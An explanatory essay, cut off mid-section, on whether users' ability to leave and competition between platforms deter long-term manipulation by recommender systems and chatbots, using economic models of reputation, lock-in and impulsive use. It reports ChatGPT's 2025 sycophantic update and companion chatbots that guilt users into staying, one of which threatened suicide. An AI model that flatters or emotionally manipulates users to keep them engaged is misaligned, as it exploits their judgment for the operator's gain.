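# Whether Users' Freedom to Leave and Competition Between Platforms Restrain Long-Term Manipulation

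## What leaving a platform means, and why a long planning horizon matters

Social networks, video services and chatbots depend on returning users for income, because advertisers pay for visits and subscribers pay by the month. Many of the companies behind these services therefore tune their software both to win the next click and to raise the chance that a person will still use the service in a month or a year. Critics worry that software with such a target will learn to manipulate people into returning. A common reply is that users are free to leave, and that a company that mistreats them will lose them to a competitor. Assessing whether that freedom restrains manipulation requires a few terms from both economics and psychology.

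Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given time, and churn is the share who have left. If 1,000 people install an app in January and 300 of them still open it in June, retention over that period is 30% and churn is 70%.

### How engineers tune a system to a target

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. A statistical model, trained on records of past behaviour, predicts how likely the user is to click on each item, like it, comment on it or watch it through. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that engineers have chosen, adds up the results to give each item a score, and sorts the items by score. If the engineers raise the weight on comments, posts that start arguments may climb the feed, although nobody at the company decided to promote arguments.

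Companies set targets at several levels, and the formula is only one of them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguish four levels. The lowest is the weights in the formula. The second is the measurements used to decide whether to launch a new feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks. Teams may also have goals for six to twelve months, which they check with a holdout experiment in which a randomly chosen group of users goes without the new features and is compared with everyone else. The highest level is company-wide goals such as revenue or the number of daily users. A company can therefore sincerely aim for users to return while its formula mostly counts clicks.

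Chatbots get their targets differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its answers on several "reward signals" (such as correctness, safety and whether users like them), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 an update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI had not intended this, and said that the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

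Clicks are easy to count, but a misleading headline earns the same click as an honest one. In 2012 YouTube moved from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mixture of clicks and watch time, and according to the company's account, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run. Engineers at Pinterest, a service for collecting images, have since written the longer target down as a formula. In a simplified form of what Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give as the ideal, the system should choose its recommendations to maximize

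J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R is 1 if the user comes back within a set time after a recommendation and 0 if not, the subscripts count periods, and E is the average over the ways the user might respond. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the next period relative to this one. If a period is a week, a return visit a year from now has a weight of about 0.004 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.59 when γ is 0.99. Economists use the same number to describe how patient a company is about income. A long-horizon optimizer is a system or company that chooses its actions for their total effect over months or years, which in the formula means a γ close to 1.

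Pinterest does not train its system on this formula directly, because return visits are rare and come late, and it is hard to tell which recommendation brought a person back. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a single day that predicts return. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and compared the roughly 4% who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks with the rest. Saving images and following long chains of related ones predicted return, but skimming many topics did not once the engineers allowed for how much each person had seen. They then made saving images and following these chains the system's targets, and retention rose in live tests. A system built for long-term retention may therefore optimise for behaviour that is observable within minutes.

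OpenAI describes its own aim in similar terms in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company plays down time spent and clicks, and writes that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. The dispute is about whether returning does show this.

### Why the horizon cuts both ways

A longer planning horizon makes losing a user matter more to a platform, but it also gives the system more time to shape the users who stay. When a reader who has been tricked too often closes the app for good, a company that plans two years ahead loses two years of visits, while one that counts only today's clicks loses nothing it cares about. But the company with the longer horizon also has two years to change its users' habits. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, no recommender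 can make a person addicted with one video, but one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook once switched off several of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than the others, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active, so a one-month test would have been misleading about the long-term effect. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that mixes popular items with risky ones that a user may love or ignore, and learns from users' choices. As the platform becomes more patient (its discount factor approaches 1), this policy comes close to the best possible outcome for both users and engagement. A patient company could therefore serve its users well with little loss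 of engagement, though it would not necessarily choose to.

By contrast, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that long-horizon training creates a direct incentive to change what people want so that they become easier to satisfy. The 2023 paper on manipulation notes that platforms adopted long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, but may have made room for slower influence that is harder to detect.

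### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition, but here it means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, in the influencer's interest and not the person's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that people can authentically endorse, but notes that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the two by process, since manipulation subverts a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny.

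Other definitions of manipulation require secrecy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence that targets weaknesses in how people decide, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues also think covertness is probably necessary. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* counts guilt trips and emotional blackmail among the familiar examples, and the victim of a guilt trip can often see what is happening. The broader definition includes such cases. It also does not require intent, since a ranking formula can exploit a weakness that no engineer thought about.

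In some companion apps, for example, a chatbot that plays a friend or lover may answer a user's goodbye with a line like "I exist solely for you" (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). The line uses guilt to prolong the session, which benefits the company, and gives no reason why staying would be good for the user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with such chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. In one case, the companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can establish that this happens but not how often, since the sample was small and included people the researchers approached because they had already posted about their experiences.

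A woman tells a video service that she is learning Spanish, and later finds the next lesson at the top of her page. The service has influenced her, and the company profits from her visit, but this is not manipulation, because she would still want the lesson if someone explained to her exactly why it appeared there. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that learn a person's routines and moods, makes a similar distinction between a reminder that serves a goal the user has stated and a personalized prompt meant to increase consumption or attachment.

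The hard cases lie in between. Carroll, Chan and colleagues imagine a recommender that steers people into a long video series because those who have sat through several episodes feel they must finish. This looks like the Spanish lesson on screen, and the viewing figures may look the same too. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the gap between impulsive and considered choices, and suggests that platforms use surveys to find out whether their content is more like junk food or salad. Where the gap persists, there is dependence, meaning that users continue out of habit, impaired self-control or emotional reliance, beyond what they would choose on reflection.

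### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what unhappy customers can do. They can stop buying, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For an online service, exit includes cutting back as well as quitting, and voice includes protests and campaigns. Managers can tell from exit that something is wrong, but not what it is. Users who speak up also give their reasons, but doing so takes effort.

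Hirschman argued that exit disciplines a firm only if managers notice the lost revenue and have the time and money to put things right. They notice nothing if hardly anyone leaves, and the firm fails before it can recover if everyone leaves at once. He thought it best to have a mix of alert customers, whose departure warns managers, and inert ones, whose money pays for the repair. Exit also fails when all the competing firms have the same fault, because unhappy customers move among them, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and no manager sees revenue fall. The customers who care most about quality also tend to leave early, and the firm then loses the complaints that might have helped those who remain. In most of this, Hirschman assumed that customers lose little or nothing by leaving unless loyalty gets in the way, an assumption that fits a brand of soap better than a social network.

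The flattering version of ChatGPT is a clear case of voice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that users in the trial preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released it on a Friday, vocal users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. There had been no time for exit to show, and the company's trial data showed users returning more often. The complaints did not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

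### Four things people call leaving

Someone who deletes an account has clearly left, and the company knows it the same day. It is much less clear whether someone has left when they cut their scrolling from two hours a day to twenty minutes. They still count as a full monthly user, but most of the advertising income from them is gone. A subscriber, by contrast, can almost stop using a service and still pay the fee every month. Long sessions can also coincide with poor retention across a whole industry. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* observes that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose a large share of their users over time.

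A user can also stay but leave part of the service by switching off a feature that causes trouble, such as notifications, autoplay or a chatbot's memory. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms often find few people use the ranking controls they offer, but that the choices of those few agree well with surveys and other measures of quality.

Moving to a rival is different again, because the rival gains. If a man deletes a video app and takes up running, the app loses a user, but no competitor earns anything by treating him better. Competition can reward restraint only when people who leave one service go to another that manipulates them less. The kind of leaving a researcher counts therefore matters. A study of deleted accounts could show almost no reaction to a worse service, while a study of minutes spent on the service could show a strong reaction among the same people.

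### What holds people in place

A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money, data, contacts or habit by moving to another service. Someone who changes banks, for example, may have to redirect every regular payment. Someone who leaves an online service may lose ten years of photographs or a chatbot's memory of past conversations.

A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to its only user but becomes hard to do without once the parents of a football team use it to arrange lifts.

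A user is locked in when they would prefer an alternative but stay because of switching costs or network effects. For example, a father in that football group is locked in if he dislikes the app but keeps it because the group arranges lifts on it. Long use alone doesn't show lock-in, because a parent may stay simply because they like the app.

Many people avoid an all-or-nothing choice by using several competing services at once, which is called multi-homing. A taxi driver, for example, may take bookings from two apps. Multi-homing makes it easy to cut back, since a person can move an hour of viewing from one video service to another without closing an account.

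In an attention market, services compete for users' time and sell access to it, usually to advertisers. Commercial radio has worked this way for a century. Listeners pay nothing, and stations sell advertisers access to them. Even services as different as a podcast and a puzzle game may compete for the same half hour on a train.

### The dispute

One side holds that manipulation makes a service worse and that users eventually notice and leave. A company that plans far ahead will therefore find manipulation unprofitable once it destroys more future income than it brings in now. The other side holds that many users do not notice or cannot easily leave, that dependence itself brings people back, and that those who switch find rivals using the same methods. Each account may hold for some services. Which one better describes a given service depends on whether its users leave when it gets worse,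 whether manipulation makes them return more or less often, whether those who want to leave can, whether rivals offer anything less manipulative, and whether the company plans as far ahead as both sides tend to assume.

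## The case that manipulation drives users away and so does not pay

Executives at large platforms often make this case themselves. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, replied to the company's critics in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). These included the makers of *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that imagines engineers turning dials to manipulate a teenage boy through his phone. Clegg objected that such accounts treat users as powerless victims. He argued that it would be self-defeating for Facebook to keep people online longer in a way that made them less likely to return. He also thought that people would only feel comfortable with ranking systems in the long run if they could see more of how these work and had more control over them.

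Two executives of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made the same argument in February 2026, when they testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram had harmed a young woman. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, accepted that something bad for people might increase the time they spend on Instagram for a while, but said that people who are unhappy with the app are "not going to use it over time" (NBC News, quoted in Shein, 2026, *Zuckerberg Defends Instagram in Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*). Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that he also told the court that people who do not feel safe in a community eventually "go and join another community".

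Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified a week earlier. According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of ‘addiction’ to describe smartphones*, he said that decisions that earn Meta money but harm people's well-being are bad for the company "over the long run". He found it hard to imagine that putting safety first would ever hurt revenue. He also said that Instagram earns less from teenagers than from any other age group, partly because they rarely click on ads. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, replied that people who join young tend to stay longer, so a teenager who earns the company little today may be worth a lot over the years.

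Meta was the defendant, so both men had an obvious reason to say this. Mosseri also admitted that it "definitely happens" that some people spend more time on Instagram than they feel good about. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, because these people are unhappy with part of their use and have not left, or at least not yet. The Daily Journal reported that Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable, but it is a poor proxy for the users Mosseri described.

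OpenAI applied similar reasoning to subscriptions in its 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for. The company told users that "Our goals are aligned with yours", because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will stay subscribed for a long time. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for short conversations as for long ones, so OpenAI has less to gain from drawing out a conversation than a company that sells advertisements. But OpenAI still gains from anything that keeps people subscribing, whether or not it is good for them.

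### The economics of reputation

Economists have worked out when the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market in which no court enforces promises, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, and sellers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But buyers share what they learn at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them by the next period.

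Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing customers is not enough to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, a firm earns nothing extra on its future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it always cheats. Honesty pays only if the price is far enough above cost that the profits the firm would lose are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5% a year, for example, a customer who brings in $1 of profit every year is worth $20 to the firm, so cheating that customer pays only if it brings in more than $20. Klein and Leffler compare the amount buyers pay above cost to "protection money".

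A free app charges its users nothing, but when they leave, it still loses the profit it would have earned from their visits. A very profitable platform has more to lose from each departure than one that barely breaks even. Competition that wipes out profits could therefore weaken a platform's motive to treat users well, even as it gives them more places to go.

Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm gains more from cheating if new customers keep arriving who have not heard of its past conduct, or if old customers forget it. They add that if everyone knows when the firm will close, the prospect of future sales cannot deter cheating in any period. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to protect, and buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality. That leaves the firm with nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies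 to every earlier period.

The economist Carl Shapiro calculated how large the extra profit has to be. In Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, a seller with a good name can "milk" it by cutting quality to the minimum, charging the old price until buyers notice, and then leaving the market. He published a later version as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). The price that just removes the temptation is

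P = C + i(C − C₀)

where C is the cost of making the good product, C₀ is the cost of making the worst one that anyone may sell, and i is the interest rate per period. Suppose a good pair of boots costs $100 to make and a shoddy pair costs $60. With interest at 5% per period, the seller needs a premium of only $2 to stay honest, provided that buyers discover the quality after one period. If they take ten periods to discover it, Shapiro's method gives a premium of about $25. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering it each period, the premium is $20.

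A safety feature is Shapiro's example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. Manipulation that bypasses a person's judgment is likely to be hard to detect too, so a platform would need a large stake in its users' future visits to refrain from it. But users can leave a platform without knowing what it is doing. Someone who regularly feels worse after an hour on an app may open it less often, even if they never ask why.

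Two further papers from the same period support both parts of this argument. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied buyers who cannot fully judge a product even after using it. He found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. Zuckerberg told the court something similar.

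### When a lost user costs more than manipulation earns

A short calculation shows how much a platform can gain from manipulation before it is worth losing users over. Suppose a platform earns m from a user in each month that the user is active, and that the user stays for another month with probability r. The platform's discount factor is γ. The income it can expect from this user, counting from today, is

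V = m + γrm + (γr)²m + … = m/(1 − γr)

Now suppose that a manipulative trick would add g to this month's income but lower the user's chance of staying by d. How large d is depends on exit sensitivity, meaning how much the chance of a user leaving rises when the service gets worse for that user. The platform gains g immediately. In exchange, it accepts an additional probability d of losing a user who would have been worth V from next month on, which costs it γdV on average. The trick loses money when g is smaller than γdV. Dividing both sides by m gives

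g/m < γd/(1 − γr)

If the platform uses the trick every month, its expected income is (m + g)/(1 − γ(r − d)), and comparing this with m/(1 − γr) gives the same condition.

Suppose a user brings in $1 a month and has a 98% chance of staying each month, and a trick lowers that chance to 97%. How much the trick must earn to be worthwhile depends heavily on how much the platform values future revenue relative to immediate revenue.

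| Discount factor γ (per month) | Value of the user, V | Monthly gain below which the trick loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.96 | about 1 cent (1%) |
| 0.9 | $8.47 | about 8 cents (8%) |
| 0.99 | $33.56 | about 33 cents (33%) |
| 1 (no discounting) | $50.00 | 50 cents (50%) |

These figures illustrate the executives' argument. A company that cares about the coming years should turn down a trick that raises monthly income by 20%, while a company that looks only a month or two ahead should use it. But the trick shortens the user's average stay from 50 months to about 33, so if it raises monthly income by more than half, it pays even for a company that does not discount the future at all.

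Exit sensitivity matters as much as patience, because the right-hand side of the condition is proportional to d. If the trick lowers a user's monthly chance of staying by only a tenth of a percentage point, then at γ = 0.99 it pays whenever it raises income by more than about 3.3%. To take the lost users into account, the company would also have to notice that its monthly losses had risen from 2% of users to 2.1%, and trace the change to the trick.

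Loyal users are worth more, so a platform loses more when they leave. At γ = 0.99, if users stayed with a probability of 90% instead of 98%, a one-point drop in that probability would outweigh only gains of up to about 9%. But users who stay because they are locked in are also less likely to leave over a trick, which makes d smaller, so platforms do not necessarily treat loyal users best.

This argument assumes that manipulation makes people less likely to return. If it makes them more likely to return, d is negative, and patience gives the platform more reason to manipulate instead of less. Suppose the trick raises the user's chance of staying from 98% to 99%. At γ = 0.99 the platform profits even if the trick costs it up to 33 cents of this month's dollar, while at γ = 0.5 it would give up only about one cent.

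The calculation leaves out some things that would make manipulation more costly. For instance, someone who leaves a social network makes it less useful to their friends and may warn others. But the calculation also overstates the loss by treating every departure as permanent, although many people drift away from an app and later return.

### When lost users can come back

Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, drop the assumption that departure is final. In their model, a platform chooses one item of content each time a user visits. The item earns some revenue and gives the user a good or bad experience, and the highest-earning items may be the ones users like least. The user's satisfaction is the running total of these experiences. This total is the model's "state", meaning that the platform needs to know nothing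 else about the user's past to choose the next item well.

A demand function f gives the probability that a user with a given level of satisfaction will visit in the next period. This probability never falls as satisfaction rises. For a user who skipped the current period, the probability is (1 − c)f, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that Calvano and colleagues call friction. When c = 0, skipping a period does not by itself make the next visit less likely, and when c = 1, a user who skips a period never returns. The platform earns nothing from absent users and cannot influence them.

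Friction in this sense makes it hard for a platform to win back a user who has left, whereas a switching cost makes it hard for the user to leave. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a phone app with notifications has less friction than a website without them, because notifications can reach people who have stopped opening the app.

They then simplify the problem by treating an absence as a delay. If a user skips three weeks and comes back, the platform still gets its income, only later and therefore discounted. The platform can act as if every user always returned, provided that it multiplies the value of each further visit by γf̃, where

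f̃ = f + (1 − f)(1 − c)fγ / [1 − γ(1 − (1 − c)f)]

The first term covers a user who comes back at once, and the second covers one who returns after missing at least one period, discounted for the wait. If lost users never return, the second term is zero and a user's value is the same as in the simpler calculation above, with f in place of r.

They use this to define modified demand elasticity, roughly the percentage by which f̃ rises when satisfaction rises by one unit. Ordinary demand elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price, while this version measures how strongly a platform's future income responds to a user's satisfaction, allowing for the platform's patience and the chance that a lapsed user comes back. The higher it is, the more a platform gains by keeping people satisfied.

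The main example has three levels of satisfaction. Users at the lowest level quit, lukewarm users return with a probability of 60%, and keen users return with a probability of 99%. The discount factor is 0.9. An ordinary item earns the platform one unit of revenue and leaves satisfaction unchanged. Each unit of satisfaction the platform adds costs it one unit of revenue.

Suppose a new user starts out lukewarm, and that making this user keen would cost 4 units. Calvano and colleagues prove that the platform's best plan is one of three. It can squeeze the user for as much as possible on the first visit and lose them, keep them lukewarm, or pay to make them keen and then keep them that way. Their formula gives these values for each plan:

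| Plan | Lapsed users return freely (c = 0) | Lost users never return (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze the user once | 5.00 | **5.00** → second best |
| Keep the user lukewarm | **6.40** → best | 2.17 |
| Make the user keen | 5.91 | **5.17** → best |

When users who leave tend to return on their own, a keen user is worth only 3.51 more than a lukewarm one, so spending 4 to make a lukewarm user keen isn't worthwhile. When users who leave never return, the difference is 7.00 and the spending is worthwhile. A platform may therefore treat people better when it has less chance of getting them back, although it earns less overall. It may even get more visits, since over 100 periods a lukewarm user who can always come back makes about 60 visits on average, while a keen user who would quit for good after one missed period makes about 63.

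The result depends on the numbers, however. Suppose making the user keen costs 5 instead of 4, and the most the platform can extract in one visit rises to match. If lost users never return, the platform does best to extract as much as it can in one visit and lose them, which earns it 6, against 4.17 for making them keen. If lost users return freely, it does better to keep them lukewarm. In this case, the platform treats people worse when lost users are less likely to return. The favourable result also requires users who are already fairly likely to come back, because when interest is low, a little more satisfaction does not bring enough future visits.

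Calvano and colleagues also find that a platform has almost no reason to hold back with users who are very satisfied or very dissatisfied. A very satisfied user will probably return after one bad experience, and a very dissatisfied user will probably stay away even after a good one, so the platform loses little by showing either of them whatever earns most on the next visit. The threat of leaving therefore does little to protect users while they are very satisfied. This may not last, because each such visit lowers their satisfaction, and the platform may then have reason to protect it again.

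### What the theorem on lifetime value guarantees

One of their theorems comes close to what the executives claim. It concerns a user's lifetime value, which is the most that the platform can expect to earn from that user in total, after discounting. Choose a level of satisfaction x* and a share of visits δ, say 10%. Suppose the user's lifetime value is at least some constant times

log(1/γ) / (δ × modified demand elasticity at x*)

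Then any plan that leaves the user at or below x* on at least 10% of visits in the long run earns the platform less than it could have earned. A profit-maximizing company will therefore not leave a valuable user dissatisfied much of the time, as long as the user's future visits depend strongly enough on satisfaction. The required value doubles if elasticity halves, and doubles again if the guarantee uses a threshold of 5% of visits instead of 10%.

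The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a platform might or might not treat less valuable users well. The constant depends on what content is available and how much each item earns, so nobody can calculate from the formula how much a real Instagram user would have to be worth to meet the condition. Calvano and colleagues say that finding the exact point at which a platform begins to invest in its users remains an open problem.

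The word "satisfaction" is also a problem, because in the model it means whatever makes a user more likely to come back. A person who is delighted with a language course and a person who cannot stop scrolling at night may have the same score. In an appendix on competing apps, Calvano and colleagues describe users at the highest level of interest as addicted. The theorem guarantees that a platform will look after a valuable user's tendency to return, which protects the user from manipulation only if manipulation weakens that tendency.

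### Five assumptions

The case needs five assumptions, the first of which is that users respond when a service gets worse. Klein and Leffler obtained a strong response by assuming that buyers tell each other everything. That assumption is harder to meet on a platform that shows each person something different, because a user with a bad feed cannot easily find out whether other people's feeds are bad too.

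This case also depends on manipulation not itself making users more likely to return. If it does, a company that plans further ahead has more reason to manipulate, and the freedom to leave is little help to people who keep coming back.

Leaving also has to be feasible. Zuckerberg's remark about joining another community assumes that people can move. Someone whose friends and photographs would stay behind may put up with a service for years, and a company that knows this can make the service worse without losing many users.

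The argument holds only if a better rival exists, at least for services that people are unwilling to do without. The profit condition does not strictly require a rival, since a lost user costs the company the same whether or not a rival gains. But few people will give up messaging, and if every messaging app uses the same tricks, unhappy users can only trade one for another, as Hirschman said of firms that share a fault.

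Finally, the company has to plan far enough ahead for the loss of a user to matter. An owner who intends to close or sell a service soon may care little about who will still be using it in three years. A company that intends to last for decades can also overlook users who leave later if its managers choose features by the results of two-week tests.

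## The case that dependence pays

People will keep using a service that treats them badly as long as leaving looks worse. How badly a platform can treat them depends partly on what they would lose by leaving and how much of the harm they notice. Economists studied both factors long before social media, mostly in markets such as banking, hotels and cigarettes. Their models suggest that a patient company can sometimes earn more from dependence than from restraint.

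### Good terms first, worse terms later

Switching costs give a seller power over its existing customers. Sellers therefore compete for customers before they are locked in, with introductory offers and price wars, as Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005). They seldom promise what their prices and quality will be years later, so the contract covers only the start of a long relationship.

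*Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), sets out the simplest version of the argument. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs $10 in each period, and switching firms would cost the customer $4. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge almost $14, because switching to a rival that charged only its $10 cost would cost the customer $14 in total. Both firms anticipate this $4 profit and bid the first-period price down to $6 to win it. The customer pays $20 over the two periods, which equals the cost of providing the service.

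A free platform can use the same power to manipulate its users instead of charging them. Suppose a social network is worth 10 a month to a user before any harm from manipulation, and a rival is worth 9. Moving would cost the equivalent of 3 a month, for example a one-off loss of 36 spread over a year. If h is the monthly harm, the user stays as long as

10 − h ≥ 9 − 3

The platform can therefore do harm of up to 4 a month. If the user perceives only half the harm, the left side becomes 10 − h/2 in the user's eyes, and the limit rises to 8. At that limit the user really gets 2 a month from the service and would get 6 by moving, even after bearing the cost of the move. In general, the most harm a user will put up with is

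(lead over the rival + switching cost) / share of the harm the user perceives

Without any switching cost, the limits in this example would be 1 and 2. Lock-in and poor perception reinforce each other, because each unit of switching cost allows two more units of harm when the user sees only half of the harm.

Switching costs can be large even where customers have nothing obvious to lose. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that American households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. A household that changes cereal loses no photographs or contacts, so habit or attachment must account for much of this cost. But researchers infer such costs from what people buy, and they assume that customers do not consider how today's choice will affect later ones.

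### Whether competition hands the profits back

The main reply to this argument is that users have already been compensated. In the two-period example, the customer overpays by $4 in the second period but saved $4 in the first. Similarly, a platform's early years with few advertisements, or a chatbot company's generous free version, may be users' share of the profits the company expects to make later. In the simple model, customers receive this compensation even if they are short-sighted, because the firms anticipate later profits and lower the first price.

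Farrell and Klemperer think this reply usually fails outside the simplest models. A free service cannot easily cut its price further. If a platform expects to earn $50 from each user it locks in, it would have to pay people to join in order to pass that money on to them, and some would take the money and never come back. The platform may spend the $50 on advertising instead, which does little for the users who later bear the harm.

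Farrell and Klemperer also point out that a firm can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that promises about price do not solve the problem when nobody can write a contract on future quality. It is hard to imagine a contract defining which recommendations a video service may make in five years. Competition also cannot fully compensate users when manipulation costs them more than it earns the company. If a trick earns the platform $4 and costs the user $8, even perfect competition will return only $4 to the user.

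Network effects also change who gets the good terms. Companies compete hardest for the early users whose choices decide which network will win. Someone who joins ten years later because all their friends are there may get the worse service without ever having had the better one. Klemperer adds that people may keep choosing a firm they expect to win, even if it never offers high quality or a low price, because each expects the others to choose it.

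Competition before lock-in may also be weak. According to Klemperer, firms with many locked-in customers tend to concentrate on them rather than compete hard for their rivals' customers. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits, so firms keep some of the gains from lock-in. He concedes that real markets provide little convincing evidence for this, although the few laboratory experiments are consistent with the models.

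Competition for new customers can work in users' favour. A firm with many locked-in customers has more to gain from exploiting them than from attracting new ones, so it sets worse terms, and a smaller firm can win the newcomers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares. But where network effects are strong, the market may tip towards a single firm instead. A firm with many locked-in customers is therefore more likely to lose market share in banking than in messaging.

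### How much harm the freedom to leave allows

So far the user has been one person comparing two services. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, divides the user into two selves. A reflective self decides whether to open the app, and correctly predicts what an average visit will be worth. An impulsive self can then prolong the visit. After each item, the impulsive self is tempted with probability p, and if tempted it moves straight on to the next. The reflective self can end the visit only when the impulsive self is not tempted. The researchers call p "moreishness", the quality that makes someone reach for one more potato chip.

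The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − q. Each item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. A visit therefore begins with a wanted phase, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. An unwanted phase follows, in which the reflective self would like to stop but the impulsive self carries on, and this lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected length of a visit and its value to the user are

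length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
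| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none | none | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that wants the longest possible visits will choose p = 5/6, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that such a platform leaves the user with no gain whatever the other numbers are, as long as the content is worth visiting for at the start and the platform can vary only its moreishness.

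The freedom to leave works perfectly in this model, because the user foresees the whole visit and quits as soon as the app stops being worthwhile. Yet it only guarantees that the user will be no worse off than without the app. The platform can take all the benefit above that point, and half of what the user watches is unwanted. Better content does not help the user if the platform responds by adding more unwanted items. If v rises from 2 to 3, the wanted items are worth 10 to the user instead of 5, and the platform can add ten unwanted items instead of five before the user quits. The freedom to leave therefore limits the total harm, but the platform can still manipulate people up to that limit, which rises as the service improves.

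The researchers assume that the platform means well and mistakes long visits for happy ones. A company that cared only about time spent would deliberately choose the same point. They also show that moreishness is not always bad, since the most tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If v in the example rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.8p, the user does best at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 6. But visits are longest at about p = 0.9, where a visit is again worth nothing.

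A platform that goes this far risks losing users. In the table, visits drop from ten items to zero as soon as p passes 5/6. A company that does not know each person's limit has reason to stay below it, although detailed data about each user would let it get closer. Under the profit condition, raising p loses the platform no users until p reaches the limit, so a series of experiments could show longer and longer visits, with no sign that the limit is near, before people suddenly quit.

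The ceiling also depends on the reflective self deciding when to open the app. In a summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Raghavan writes that return visits may reflect a mixture of both selves. If a notification tempts someone into opening an app they had decided to avoid, the visit can leave them worse off than if they had never had the app.

### Costs that users do not see

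Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a competitor may gain nothing by warning a rival's users about this kind of treatment. For example, suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests do not think about parking or telephone calls when they book, but spend $20 during their stay on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition between hotels therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80.

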